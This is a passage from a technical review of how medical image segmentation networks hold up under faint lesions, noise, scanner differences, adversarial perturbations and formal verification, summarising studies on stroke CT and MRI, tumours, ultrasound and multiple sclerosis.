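Noise and missing data can also remove information, so a network that scores poorly on such scans isn't necessarily fragile. *Robustness of breast lesion segmentation under MRI undersampling* (Rotkopf, Schlimbach and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of network on scans with missing measurements. MRI scanners record an image as a set of spatial frequencies, called k-space, and can save time by skipping some of them. One network worked on ordinary images, while the other processed k-space first and then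 the image. They performed equally well with complete data, but the k-space network kept substantially more of its accuracy as more measurements were skipped. Some of the ordinary network's loss was therefore avoidable. That doesn't make the network fragile, because ordinary MRI images keep only the signal's strength and discard its phase, which the k-space network could still use.

### Small losses under uniform changes

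The most reassuring result comes from liver tumours on CT. *Precise Liver Tumor Segmentation in CT Using a Hybrid Deep Learning-Radiomics Framework* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that combines a U-Net with steps to remove false alarms and refine the tumour's edge. On scans from 300 patients, the system had a mean Dice score of 0.88. The researchers then added noise with a standard deviation of up to 10 HU and scaled all intensities up or down by as much as 10%. Even the strongest change lowered the score by less than 0.01.

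Li and colleagues trained the system without any augmentation, so it had not learned this tolerance from altered training scans. The way it sets its probability cut-off may have helped. It calculates a cut-off for each scan from the distribution of the network's outputs, instead of using a fixed value of 0.5. If a change lowers all the probabilities together, this cut-off can move down with them, while a fixed one would miss part of the tumour.

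The test was also fairly easy for tumours that stand out well. The toy model's 14-by-14 averages reduce 10 HU of added noise to 0.7 HU, which would matter for a stroke with 3 HU of contrast but hardly for a liver tumour with 40 HU. Scaling the whole scan by 10% changes the liver tumour's contrast by only 4 HU and leaves Fisher's ratio unchanged.

Li and colleagues scaled the intensities to imitate differences in contrast injection. Real injections don't affect all tissue uniformly, because tumour and liver take up the agent at different times. Multiplying all intensities by 0.9 or 1.1 can't turn a bright tumour dark, as a longer wait after injection did in the measurements that Hu and colleagues cite. The result shows that the system tolerates a modest change of scale, but it doesn't establish whether the system tolerates differences in injection timing.

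Noise and scaling may have affected small tumours more than the average indicates, because Li and colleagues calculated the Dice score over each patient's whole scan. On unaltered scans, the system scored 0.92 for tumours above 30 mm and 0.74 for those below 10 mm. They did not report these effects separately for each tumour size. Missing a few small tumours could easily lower the overall score by less than 0.01.

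### Why whole-image tests can miss a weakness to lesion changes

A percentage change in intensity that is harmless across the whole scan can make a lesion hard to detect when it affects only the lesion. If a stroke measures 32 HU and the surrounding brain tissue 35 HU, raising all intensities by 10% increases the difference between them from 3 to 3.3 HU. Raising only the stroke by 10% brings it to 35.2 HU, which leaves almost no contrast, and the toy detector would find practically none of the stroke. A network could therefore perform perfectly on a test like that of Li and colleagues and still miss the lesion after a much smaller change inside it.

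Normalisation makes the whole-image test easier still, because in MRI, z-scoring can cancel a uniform change before it reaches the network. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* avoids this problem by applying noise, blur, gamma and uneven brightness before normalisation, which can't undo them. *BrainDINO* (2026), which compares networks trained on large collections of brain scans, also alters the raw scans before normalising them. But neither design holds lesion contrast at a chosen value. Gamma, for example, changes contrast by an amount that depends on the original brightness of the lesion and its surroundings, so two patients in the same test receive different changes.

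Whole-image tests can also overstate a network's sensitivity to lesion contrast. Changing the scanner settings alters the brightness of grey matter, white matter and fluid as well as the lesion, so the network's score may fall because the healthy tissue differs from the training images. In the FLAIR simulation, lesion contrast and healthy tissue changed together at every point of the grid, so the fitted surface can't separate their effects.

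Reporting the contrast of every lesion in every altered scan would remove much of this uncertainty. Researchers could then plot whether the network found each lesion against the lesion's actual contrast instead of a severity level. Comparing lesions with equal contrast but different surroundings would show how much the surroundings affect detection.

The signal equation allows a more direct test, because T1 and T2 can be set separately for each tissue. At a TE of 140 ms and a TI of 2,800 ms, shortening only the illustrative lesion's T2 from 150 to 123 ms would make it 12% brighter than white matter instead of 37%, without changing the healthy brain. Changing the scanner settings to a TE of 84 ms and a TI of 2,900 ms gives the same relative brightness but alters every tissue. nnU-Net's score at those settings is 0.37, according to the fitted surface. If nnU-Net scored about the same after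 the lesion-only change, lesion contrast would account for most of the drop in score. A much higher score would mean that the altered healthy tissue had caused a large part of the drop.

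## Worst-case perturbations and formal bounds

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the changes without looking inside the network. In adversarial tests, they instead search for the most harmful change of a given size, even if a scanner is unlikely to produce it. *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* notes that researchers use these tests mostly to study robustness, because clinical MRI systems are usually closed and need a password, which makes deliberate attacks less of a concern.

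Vulnerability to such a perturbation also differs from sensitivity to lesion brightness. For example, suppose a filter computes a weighted sum of 100 voxels, half weighted +0.01 and half −0.01. Raising every voxel by 2 HU leaves the sum unchanged. Raising the first half by 2 HU and lowering the second half by 2 HU changes the sum by 2 HU, although the mean intensity stays the same. The toy detector has only positive weights, so its worst change inside the lesion is uniform brightening. A real network has weights of both signs, and its worst case may look nothing like a fading lesion.

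### Results for brain scans and ultrasound

Paschali and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, ran some of the earliest adversarial tests on medical images. They trained three networks to outline normal brain structures on MRI, then altered the scans using perturbations computed on separately trained networks. The mean squared change was 0.002 to 0.004, so a typical voxel changed by 4% to 6% of the intensity range if intensities ran from 0 to 1.

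Averaged over all the attacks, the Dice score fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a U-Net and from 0.86 to 0.67 for a DenseNet, which has more skip connections. Random noise that altered the images' structure by the same amount lowered the U-Net's score by only 10% and the DenseNet's by 1%. This fits the toy model, in which random changes mostly cancel. SegNet, which has no skip connections, scored 0.47 under attack, about the same as the U-Net, so skip connections alone don't explain the DenseNet's advantage.

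The best-known result for lesions comes from *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). Liu and colleagues used MRI scans of 283 patients with gliomas, a fifth of them for testing, and let each voxel change by up to 5% of the image's maximum intensity. Their strongest attack reduced a 3D U-Net's Dice score by 47.5% for the whole tumour and by 65.6% for the part that takes up contrast agent. The changes were hard to see, but 5% can be large for some lesions. On a CT image with a range of 60 HU, it would be 3 HU, the toy stroke's entire contrast. They also warn that their perturbations may not match natural variation.

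The perturbations covered the whole image, so a lower Dice score could mean missed tumour, false tumour or both. *Stratification by Tumor Grade Groups in a Holistic Evaluation of Machine Learning* distinguished these errors by measuring sensitivity and specificity. Under strong attacks, its three glioma networks lost sensitivity but kept their specificity, which the paper interprets as marking too little of the tumour. However, specificity falls only slightly even when false alarms are large. If a tumour fills 2% of the brain, a false alarm as large as the tumour lowers specificity by only about 2 percentage points. The network trained only on glioblastomas was the least robust, possibly because these tumours look fairly alike, which would fit the earlier suggestion that a narrow range of training lesions makes a network fragile.

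Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, searched for changes that resemble speckle, the grain present in all ultrasound images, and applied them near the borders of 31 thyroid nodules. The mean Dice score of their U-Net fell from 0.76 to 0.47, with losses for individual nodules ranging from 0.04 to 0.78. A second attack disturbed the image's spatial frequencies. It changed a typical pixel by a similar amount, about 2% of the intensity range, but lowered the mean score only to 0.65, which suggests that the pattern of a change matters as well as its size.

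A generic search that altered individual pixels lowered the score by 0.01, but its total change was about 20 times smaller than the speckle's. The speckle result is a worst case because the search used the expert's mask as a guide. Comparing it with ordinary speckle of the same strength would show how much of the loss came from the search.

None of these attacks changed only the lesion. *LatAtk* perturbs only the lesion, but it targets networks that classify images rather than segment them.

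### Texture before and after an attack

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) examines which image features change when an attack succeeds. The U-Net assesses CT image quality using scans of a plastic phantom. It predicts, on a scale from 0 to 3, how confident a human reader would be that a small cylinder is present, and it estimates the cylinder's position but doesn't outline it. The cylinders were 3 to 7 mm wide, with contrast levels of 45 and 55 HU.

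They calculated 93 features of intensity and texture for 723 images, each before and after an attack. Most features, including the global intensity statistics, hardly changed. The clearest exception was cluster shade, a texture feature based on pairs of neighbouring pixels with grey levels i and j:

cluster shade = Σ (i + j − μ_i − μ_j)³ × p(i, j).

Here p(i, j) is the share of pairs with levels i and j, and μ_i and μ_j are the mean levels. The value is high when a few pairs are much brighter than the rest. When attacks on the confidence rating succeeded, cluster shade rose by about 35% with one method and 20% with another. It barely changed in attacks on the estimated position.

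Balli and colleagues conclude that the network is sensitive to subtle changes in local texture. Their evidence shows an association, and whatever misled the network may also have raised cluster shade as a side effect. The images on which attacks succeeded may also have differed from the start. A 0.7 rise in cluster shade is 35% from a starting value of 2, but only 3.5% from 20. A more direct test would be to change the texture alone and check whether the rating changes with it.

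An image's global statistics can stay stable even if the cylinder's own contrast changes. If the cylinder fills 1% of the image, fading it by 5 HU shifts the image's mean by only 0.05 HU. The result therefore gives modest support to the hypothesis that networks rely on texture to detect objects. It gives less support to the same hypothesis about segmentation, because drawing a mask is more like locating an object than detecting one.

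### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds perturbed images to the training set while keeping the correct answers. *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) describes it as a mainstream route to robustness. Balli and colleagues gave the original image x and its perturbed version x′ equal weight in the training error:

total error = 0.5 × error(x) + 0.5 × error(x′).

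This cut the success rate of the stronger attack on the confidence rating from 52% to 7%, with no significant loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The perturbations have to be recomputed as the network learns, since retraining on a stored set of perturbed images made no difference. Larger one-step perturbations still succeeded in up to about 60% of cases.

If a retrained network segments the images correctly despite these small changes, the images still contain the information needed for segmentation, and the original network was fragile in the sense used earlier. But a lower attack success rate can also mean that the search for damaging changes works less well on the retrained network.

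In Liu and colleagues' tests on gliomas, adversarial training and distillation, which retrains a network on the probabilities from an earlier one, both helped more than training with random noise. No defence restored the original network's accuracy on unaltered scans. Dietrich and McShannon tried blurring and filtering the altered ultrasound images, which is simpler and requires no retraining. This recovered 0.10 of the 0.29 lost, but they didn't search for new attacks against the filtered system.

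Adversarial training makes sense only if the perturbations leave the lesion visible. If each voxel of the toy stroke may change by 3 HU, some training scans will have no lesion contrast left, and training will reward the network for marking a lesion that is no longer visible in the intensities. Resistance to adversarial patterns also does not guarantee a flatter response curve when a lesion fades, so fading needs a separate test.

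### Proving that a mask will not change

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is safe, because a better search might succeed. Formal verification starts from a set of allowed changes and calculates bounds on the network's output for the whole set. It then gives each voxel one of three labels:

- **Robust:** the voxel keeps its original class under every allowed change.
- **Non-robust:** its class differs from the original under every allowed change.
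- **Unknown:** some changes alter the class and others don't, or the bounds are too loose to decide.

Suppose the perturbation set for the toy detector contains every uniform brightening of the lesion from 0 to 1 HU. A voxel whose local average starts 3.2 HU darker than normal brain ends up 2.2 to 3.2 HU darker, always beyond the 1.5 HU cut-off, so it is robust. A voxel that starts 2.0 HU darker ends up 1.0 to 2.0 HU darker, which spans the cut-off, so it is unknown. It would be non-robust if the brightening ranged from 1 to 2 HU instead. No voxel can be non-robust if the set includes the unaltered scan.

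Real networks are much harder to verify because they set negative values to zero after each convolution. If n of the convolution outputs could be positive or negative, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs to check.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by accepting a probabilistic guarantee. One of the networks tested was a U-Net with 14.8 million parameters that outlines lungs on chest X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels. The researchers randomly chose 2,621 or 15,726 pixels (1% or 6% of the image) from those brighter than 150 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each chosen pixel could darken independently, as far as black. They give the perturbation level as 5/255, which seems to be the range of values a darkened pixel can take rather than the size of the change, since turning any of these pixels black changes its value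 by more than 150.

The method runs the network on thousands of random draws from the allowed set. It encloses the outputs of about 4,000 draws in a geometric shape, then widens the shape until it contains all but one of 8,000 further outputs. This gives a range for each pixel's score, from which the labels follow. With 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of new random draws will stay within the bounds at every pixel. To see why, suppose that 0.1% of draws fell outside. The chance of finding no more than one of them among 8,000 would be

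0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰ + 8000 × 0.001 × 0.999⁷⁹⁹⁹ = 0.003.

This guarantee covers random draws, not every change in the set, and the difference can be large. If each of the 196 voxels in the toy detector's square brightens independently by a random amount from 0 to 2 HU, their average brightening is 1 HU and varies between draws by only about 0.04 HU. A voxel whose average starts 2.8 HU darker than normal brain ends up close to 1.8 HU darker in practically every draw, so the method would label it robust. But the set also allows all 196 voxels to brighten by 2 HU, a coordinated change that independent random draws are unlikely to include. The voxel's average is then only 0.8 HU darker than normal brain, and the detector misses it.

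Stuart and Duggirala (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, offer a stricter guarantee for 3D U-Nets. A TensorStar describes a set of scans as

I = a + α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ,

where a is a base scan, each g is a pattern of change and each α is its strength, within fixed limits. Convolutions act on each pattern separately, so the method can follow them exactly. Where a value might be positive or negative, it uses a region that contains every possible result. The bounds then hold for all allowed changes, although they may be wider than necessary.

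| | Hashemi and colleagues | Stuart and Duggirala |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Lungs on X-ray | Kidneys on CT |
| Image size | 512 × 512 | 32 × 32 × 32 |
| Guarantee | At least 99.9% of random draws, with 99.7% confidence | Every allowed change |
| Time per test | 5.6 minutes on average | 44 minutes to 159 hours when completed |

Stuart and Duggirala measure fragility as the number of voxels whose class can change, divided by the number of kidney voxels. In one scan, turning up to 50 bright voxels almost black gave a fragility of 0.25. Their test images were so coarse that the kidney filled only about 80 to 170 voxels, so each voxel whose class can change adds roughly 0.01 to the fragility. A 512 × 512 × 512 scan has 4,096 times as many voxels as these images, and they estimate that verification would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient to handle one.

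They also tested beam hardening, a CT artefact that makes the centre of a scan too dark, using a single number to control the whole pattern. With the darkening at the centre between 50 and 51 units, fragility was 0.11, 0.19 and 0.33 in three scans. Almost all of this fragility came from the 50-unit darkening itself, which one ordinary run of the network would have revealed. Verification also proved that no value between 50 and 51 would alter the result, except possibly at one voxel per scan.

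### A lesion-only shift as a one-parameter problem

A lesion-only brightness shift also needs just one number. With the tapered edit described earlier, the allowed scans are

I_b = I + b × w, for b from 0 to X.

This is a TensorStar with one pattern, the taper w, and one strength, b.

Other verification tools can handle the same problem if b becomes an extra input to the network. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) does this for whole-image brightness by adding one input that affects every pixel equally. For a lesion, the input would affect each voxel in proportion to w, so each patient would need a separate first layer. A benchmark in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) already uses a separate network for each photograph, and it describes uneven brightness with only 16 numbers.

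The voxel labels would give a guaranteed minimum Dice score. If R voxels of the expert's mask G are certain to remain marked as lesion, and P voxels outside it might be marked, then

Dice ≥ 2R / (R + P + |G|).

With |G| = 100, R = 80 and P = 10, the Dice score can't fall below 0.84. The largest X that keeps this minimum above the acceptable limit is a lower bound on the failure shift, and any failure found by ordinary testing gives an upper bound. If verification rules out failure for shifts up to 1.2 HU and a test finds a failure at 1.5 HU, the failure shift lies between 1.2 and 1.5 HU.

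Random draws also work far better with one parameter. If b is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2 HU, Hashemi and colleagues' guarantee would leave at most 0.1% of the range uncovered, or 0.002 HU in total. The result is then close to an ordinary response curve with very fine steps.

Exact verification would still be difficult. CT normalisation with fixed values fits the scheme, but TensorStars does not yet handle z-scoring or instance normalisation, where the standard deviation depends on b. Computing time and memory are also obstacles. The beam-hardening tests had only one parameter, but each one-unit range took between 15 and 84 hours, and a wider range across more slices ran out of memory. Covering 100 units one at a time would take at least two months on the same computer.

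No published study appears to have formally verified a segmentation network against a brightness shift confined to the lesion. *Generative Neural Network Verification in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Johnson, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) reports formal verification of multiple sclerosis segmentation on 3D MRI, but the project summary describes the perturbations only as adversarial transformations and gives no scores. The related software has since added support for 3D scans and a probabilistic mode (Johnson, 2026, *NNV3*).

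DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam used the most similar method in *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*. They verified small networks that classify chest X-rays and skin lesions, applying the same brightness shift to every pixel of a 28 by 28 image. This shared shift produced more failures than independent changes to each pixel, but it was allowed to reach 5 or 10 units out of 255, while the independent changes were limited to between 1 and 5. With equal limits, a shared shift can't cause more failures, because it is one of the changes that the independent limits allow.

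Dropping the shared parameter can make a test far too strict. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial for the same verification software, gives every pixel its own range in its examples of gamma and uneven brightness. Suppose a stroke is 3 HU darker than the surrounding brain, and the whole CT scan may shift by up to 2 HU in either direction. A shared shift preserves that difference. With independent ranges, the stroke may rise by 2 HU while the brain falls by 2 HU, which makes the stroke 1 HU brighter. A verifier would then have to label much of the lesion unknown, even if uniform shifts had no effect on the network's output.

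## What patient data show about lesion contrast and scanner differences

Lesions differ in contrast from patient to patient, and the same lesion can look different on two scanners. Patient data can show how often hospitals see lesions faint enough to be hard to segment, and how often networks miss them. They are weaker evidence about causes. A faint lesion often also differs from a clear one in size, age or location, so a low score doesn't prove that faintness caused it.

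### A proposed contrast threshold for stroke CT

Moreau and colleagues tried to find the contrast below which a network can no longer segment a stroke. They used CT scans of 108 patients, taken a day after doctors had removed a clot from a brain artery. Strokes are hard to outline on CT, so the researchers drew the reference masks on MRI scans from day 6. They divided the CT scans into slices and kept the 3,772 that contained more than 1 cm² of lesion. They trained a standard U-Net on 3,527 of these slices and tested it on the other 245, which came from separate patients chosen so that the test slices covered the range of Fisher's ratios evenly.

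Most of the original slices had very low contrast. To balance the training set, the researchers darkened lesions in steps of 2 HU and made patchy lesions more even by shifting some of their pixels by another 2 HU. Adding these altered slices improved all the average scores, most clearly at intermediate contrast. It also quadrupled the number of training slices, to 14,415, so some of the gain may come from the larger training set.

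The network did worse on slices with a Fisher's ratio below 0.05. These slices contained 82% of the lesions it missed completely and made up 77% of the slices with a Dice score under 0.1. As the researchers raised the minimum ratio for including a slice, the detection rate rose quickly up to 0.05 and slowly after that. The clustering algorithm's groups, described earlier, also best matched a split at 0.05.

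However, a smooth decline would give the same result. Suppose the share of lesions missed halves with every 0.02 rise in Fisher's ratio, with no threshold anywhere. If the test slices cover a wide range of ratios evenly, the share of all misses that lie below 0.05 is

1 − 2^(−0.05/0.02) = 0.82.

The detection rate on this curve also rises quickly and then levels off. The two clusters do not prove that there are two kinds of slice, because an algorithm set to find two groups will divide even continuous data. The groups also overlapped, because the network did well on some faint slices. A Fisher's ratio of 0.05 is therefore better understood as a rough warning level than as a point at which the network stops working.

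The 82% figure also doesn't show how often the network misses a faint lesion. About 40% of the training data lay below 0.05. If the same was true of the test set, it had 98 faint slices. If the network missed 50 slices in total, 82% of those would be 41 faint slices, or 42% of all the faint ones. If it missed only 11, 82% would be 9 faint slices, or 9% of all the faint ones.

The test set also contained only 5% of the patients, which is five or six people with roughly 45 slices each. Neighbouring slices of one stroke have similar contrast and share labelling errors, so a single patient with a faint stroke could account for many of the misses.

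The reference masks may create part of the link between contrast and accuracy, because a mask larger than the visible lesion can lower both. Suppose a stroke on CT is 4 HU darker than the brain around it, with noise of 7 HU, but has grown by day 6 so that the MRI mask is twice as large as the area visible on CT. Half the mask then covers tissue that still looks healthy on CT. The measured contrast falls to 2 HU and Fisher's ratio falls from 0.16 to 0.04, below the threshold. A network that marks the visible stroke perfectly gets a Dice score of 0.67.

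Moreau and colleagues then trained a new network without the slices below 0.05. Its scores hardly changed, even on a test set that included faint slices, and training took 80 minutes instead of 110. They conclude that the network learned nothing useful from the faint slices. Alternatively, what it learned from clearer lesions may already have applied to faint ones. Either way, training on faint lesions didn't produce the benefit that the toy model predicts, perhaps because their labels were the least reliable.

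Both networks scored about as well on 125 other patients from the same hospital. These patients had severe strokes, and the researchers included only those whose strokes annotators could outline on CT, so the sample favours visible lesions. Both networks did much worse on 60 patients scanned in the acute phase, when strokes are fainter. Moreau and colleagues also cite a competition in which the best team reached a Dice score of 0.67 on MRI but only 0.20 on CT for the same acute stroke patients. Differences between patients can't explain that gap, but CT and MRI differ in much more than lesion contrast.

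### Early and late scans of the same strokes

On diffusion MRI, where a fresh stroke appears bright, accuracy also rises with contrast. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning-based detection and segmentation of diffusion abnormalities in acute ischemic stroke*, trained a network on 1,390 scans and tested it on 459. The rank correlation with Dice score was 0.65 for lesion contrast and 0.44 for lesion volume, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two always rise together. For six other networks, the correlation between contrast and Dice score was between 0.60 and 0.65.

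Liu and colleagues also tested 140 patients from another dataset, each scanned within three hours of the stroke and again about a day later. Median contrast rose from 1.67 to 3.13 on their scale, and the mean Dice score rose from 0.51 to 0.75. The network missed the stroke completely in 10% of the early scans and 2% of the later ones. But the strokes had also grown, from a median of 7 ml to 17 ml, and large lesions are easier to segment. The table therefore groups the results by lesion size, with the number of scans in brackets.

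| Lesion size | Dice within 3 hours | Dice after about 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.37 (39) | 0.51 (21) |
| Medium | 0.49 (51) | 0.75 (43) |
| Large | 0.64 (50) | 0.81 (76) |

The early scans scored lower in every size group, so growth doesn't account for the whole difference. The groups don't contain the same patients at both times, because many lesions grew enough to move into a larger size group.

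Contrast is still not the only possible explanation. Experts find early strokes harder to outline, which makes the reference masks less certain. Also, only 17% of the training scans had a recorded time within six hours of the first symptoms. The network may have done badly because it was trained on few early strokes, rather than because their contrast was too low to use.

The scanner's manufacturer seems to have mattered less than the timing. Siemens machines produced 87% of the training scans and none of the scans in the second dataset, yet medium and large lesions on the later scans scored about as well as those in the original test set, which also came mostly from Siemens machines. Small lesions scored worse, with a Dice score of 0.51 compared with 0.68, but there were only 21 of them.

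### Different networks on the same faint strokes

Running several networks on the same scans removes many of these alternative explanations, because every network is tested on the same lesions and labels. Roca and colleagues did this with 590 stroke patients from 20 hospital centres in northern France, all scanned before treatment to remove a clot. They compared their own program, ISLA, with nnU-Net trained on the same data and with three networks that other groups had already trained.

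ISLA's lead over the three existing networks grew as the lesions' contrast-to-noise ratio fell. Some of those networks' loss of accuracy on faint lesions was therefore avoidable, which makes the networks fragile in the sense used earlier. Roca and colleagues correlated contrast with the difference between two networks' Dice scores rather than with each network's score, so this result doesn't show how steeply any one network's accuracy declines.

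Training data may explain more of the difference than network design. ISLA and nnU-Net trained on the same scans, and ISLA's lead showed no significant link with contrast. A second version of ISLA also learned from 1,505 unlabelled scans from the test patients' hospitals, and its lead over nnU-Net grew as contrast fell. Its overall gain was small, however, with a median Dice score of 0.781 against 0.772 for the first version and 0.765 for nnU-Net.

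The results also show that how often networks fail seriously on real strokes depends heavily on the program. DeepISLES, which combines the best programs from a 2022 stroke competition, had a median Dice score of 0.644, and the middle half of its scores spanned 0.743. Since no score can exceed 1, it must have scored below 0.26 on at least a quarter of the patients. The middle half of nnU-Net's scores spanned only 0.185. DeepISLES was usually right when it marked tissue as lesion, with a median precision of 0.865, so its main fault was missing lesion tissue.

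Two radiologists independently outlined 28 of the strokes and agreed with each other better than any network agreed with the reference masks. The scans therefore probably contained information that the networks did not use. However, the radiologists sometimes also consulted a type of MRI scan that ISLA does not use, which gave them an advantage in doubtful cases.

### Weaker links in tumours

There is less evidence for tumours. In *Enhancing efficiency in paediatric brain tumour segmentation*, an nnU-Net outlined the tumours of 53 children. The typical Dice score was 0.75 (standard deviation 0.34) for the enhancing part of the tumour, which brightens after an injection of contrast agent, and 0.85 (standard deviation 0.21) for the whole tumour. The volume errors were closer, at 18% and 16%. The paper reports that accuracy rose with the strength of the brightening and that mildly enhancing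 regions were segmented least accurately. The experts in the study also disagreed about the enhancing part.

The researchers put the poorest images only in the training set, so the test was easier than routine use. They also deleted every separate piece of mask smaller than 0.125 ml, about the size of a ball 6 mm across. This step can turn a gradual loss into a sudden one. If a mask shrinks from 0.20 to 0.13 ml as the lesion fades, it remains in the output, but at 0.12 ml it is deleted. Some abrupt failures may therefore come from this rule and not from the network.

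In *MSTT-199*, Reasat, Chenard and colleagues (2024) found little connection between brightness and accuracy in 199 tumours of muscle, fat and other soft tissue. Their U-Net used T1 and T2 MRI scans. A tumour's mean intensity on T1 had a weak positive correlation with the Dice score for fat tumours and no positive effect for the other four tumour types.

This result is only weak evidence against an effect of contrast, because a bright tumour doesn't necessarily stand out. For example, a fatty tumour with an intensity of 200 in normal fat at 190 has a contrast of 10, while a darker tumour at 90 in muscle at 40 has a contrast of 50. Most of the other tumours were also brighter on T2, so the network did not have to find them on T1. In several of the failures that Reasat and colleagues show, the tumour matched the intensity of the tissue around it.

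Tumour type and location had clearer effects. The mean Dice score was 0.82 for myxoid tumours, which have a jelly-like texture and are usually uniform, but 0.51 for fibrous ones. Among fibrous tumours, the mean was 0.70 for the 21 in the thigh and 0.22 for the five in the lower leg. Researchers who ignored location could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of intensity.

### What else makes a lesion difficult

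Small lesions get lower Dice scores than large ones even if the network outlines both equally precisely. If a mask is 1 mm too small all round, a spherical lesion with a radius of 10 mm scores 0.84, but one with a radius of 3 mm scores 0.46. Where faint lesions tend to be small, contrast will therefore correlate with the Dice score even if it has no effect on the network. A fair comparison needs lesions of similar size, or a measure such as the distance between the predicted and reference boundaries.

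Experts also disagree more about some lesions than others, which limits the score a network can reach. In the study of children's brain tumours, low-grade gliomas had the lowest agreement between experts of any tumour type (0.72) and the lowest network score (0.82).

In *Difficulty Estimation for Image-Specific Medical Image Segmentation Quality Control*, Fournel, Bartoli and colleagues (2025) examined which image and lesion features go with such disagreement. Three radiologists outlined COVID-19 lesions on 7,740 lung CT slices, and one of them did so twice. Agreement averaged 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.13 across slices. The researchers correlated the agreement on each slice with the features. The table gives the strongest correlation in each of four feature groups (texture, shape, border and image quality), plus the correlations for size and position, which also belong to the shape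 group.

| Feature | Correlation with agreement |
|---|---|
| Texture inside the lesion (most fragmented) | −0.57 |
| Length of the outline relative to area | −0.56 |
| Lesion size | 0.49 |
| Differences across the lesion's border | −0.30 |
| Image quality in healthy lung | −0.25 |
| Usual or unusual position in the lung | 0.16 |

Texture and shape mattered more than the features that compare the two sides of the border, which are the closest to lesion contrast here. But this ranking is uncertain, because the border features did slightly better when the researchers used each group of features to predict a patient's average agreement. Their average error was 4.8 percentage points, against 5.1 for texture and 5.5 for shape.

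These lesions also have far more contrast than a faint stroke. Their intensities range from about −700 HU, where the air spaces are partly filled, to 100 HU, where they are completely filled, so a change of 2 HU would be trivial in most of them. Fournel and colleagues measured disagreement between people. Their result means that a network tested on fragmented lesions may score badly because the reference masks are uncertain, but it doesn't show that fragmented texture misleads a network.

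### The same patients on different scanners

In *Scanner-specific optimisation of automated lesion segmentation in MS*, van Nederpelt, Pontillo and colleagues (2024) scanned 30 people with multiple sclerosis twice on each of three MRI scanners: a 3-tesla GE, a 1.5-tesla Siemens Sola and a 3-tesla Siemens Vida. They kept each scanner's usual clinical settings. Each person's six scans took place within four hours, so any real change in the lesions would have been negligible.

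They tested two older programs, nicMSlesions and LST. nicMSlesions is a convolutional network, while LST uses logistic regression, a simpler method that also gives each voxel a probability of being lesion. In the table, volume error is the standard error of one measurement, expressed as a percentage of the program's average lesion volume.

| Program | Volume error, same scanner | Volume error, different scanners | Dice, GE | Dice, Sola | Dice, Vida |
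|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nicMSlesions, default | 6.7% | 50.8% | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| nicMSlesions, retrained for each scanner | 7.5% | 31.0% | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| LST, default | 14.2% | 154.2% | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| LST, cut-off set for each scanner | 11.2% | 51.6% | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The default network's volume error was more than seven times as large between scanners as on one scanner, although its mean Dice scores differed by only 0.07. For follow-up, the useful quantity is the smallest change that is unlikely to be measurement error:

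smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error.

For the default network, this is 18.5% of the average lesion volume if the patient returns to the same scanner and 141% if the patient moves to another. A patient's lesions could therefore double in volume between scans on different scanners, and the program could not distinguish the growth from the effect of changing scanners.

The LST results show one way this happens. For each scanner, van Nederpelt and colleagues chose the probability cut-off that worked best for a single patient, then tested it on the others. This almost doubled the Dice score on both Siemens scanners, while on the GE scanner the default of 0.5 was already best. The scans and the trained model had not changed, so the Siemens scans still contained much of the information needed, and a fixed cut-off had discarded it, as in the toy detector.

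Retraining the last two layers of nicMSlesions on one patient's scan for each scanner also helped. The average lesion volumes from the three scanners no longer differed significantly, but the error for individual patients was still 31%, which a hospital would miss if it compared only the averages.

Scan settings may have affected the measured lesion volumes more than field strength did. The two Siemens scanners gave closely matching volumes despite their different field strengths, while the GE scanner agreed less well with both. The Siemens scanners used almost identical FLAIR settings, with echo times of 388 and 386 ms and inversion times of 1,600 and 1,650 ms. The GE scanner used an echo time of 129 ms and an inversion time of 2,340 ms. Van Nederpelt and colleagues suggest that the GE version of the FLAIR sequence produces slightly different contrast, which would fit the simulations of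 these settings described earlier. However, they did not compare each lesion's contrast between scanners, and slice thickness also differed.

Their Dice scores have a further weakness, because the experts drew the reference masks on an average of the three scanners' images, which was clearer than any single scan. Some of the lesions they marked may have been hard to see in the 1.5-tesla scans alone. That would lower the 1.5-tesla scanner's Dice score but wouldn't affect the comparison of lesion volumes between scanners, which doesn't use the expert masks.

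Software measures normal anatomy much more consistently than lesions, at least in large structures. *Scan-rescan reliability assessment of brain volumetric analysis across scanners and software solutions* (2025) tested seven programs on same-day scans from six scanners. With the two most consistent programs, measured total brain volume typically varied by less than 0.09% between sessions on the same scanner. The choice of program affected the volumes more than the choice of scanner did. Measurements of small structures are less consistent. In *Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain MRI Segmentation Across Scanners and Time*, Kondrateva, Barg and Vasiliev (2025) found variations of up to 7–8% in structures such as the amygdala, even under controlled conditions. A lesion is often smaller still, and it has no standard position or shape to guide the program.

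Researchers can make a similar comparison on CT without scanning anyone twice, by reconstructing the same raw data in two ways. Okimoto and colleagues did this, but had radiologists rather than a segmentation network judge the images. Running a network on both versions would keep the patient, the moment and the X-ray dose the same, though noise and sharpness would still change along with contrast. The effect of contrast injection timing is harder to isolate, because the two scans must be taken at different times and the patient may move between them.

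### A current network at a new hospital

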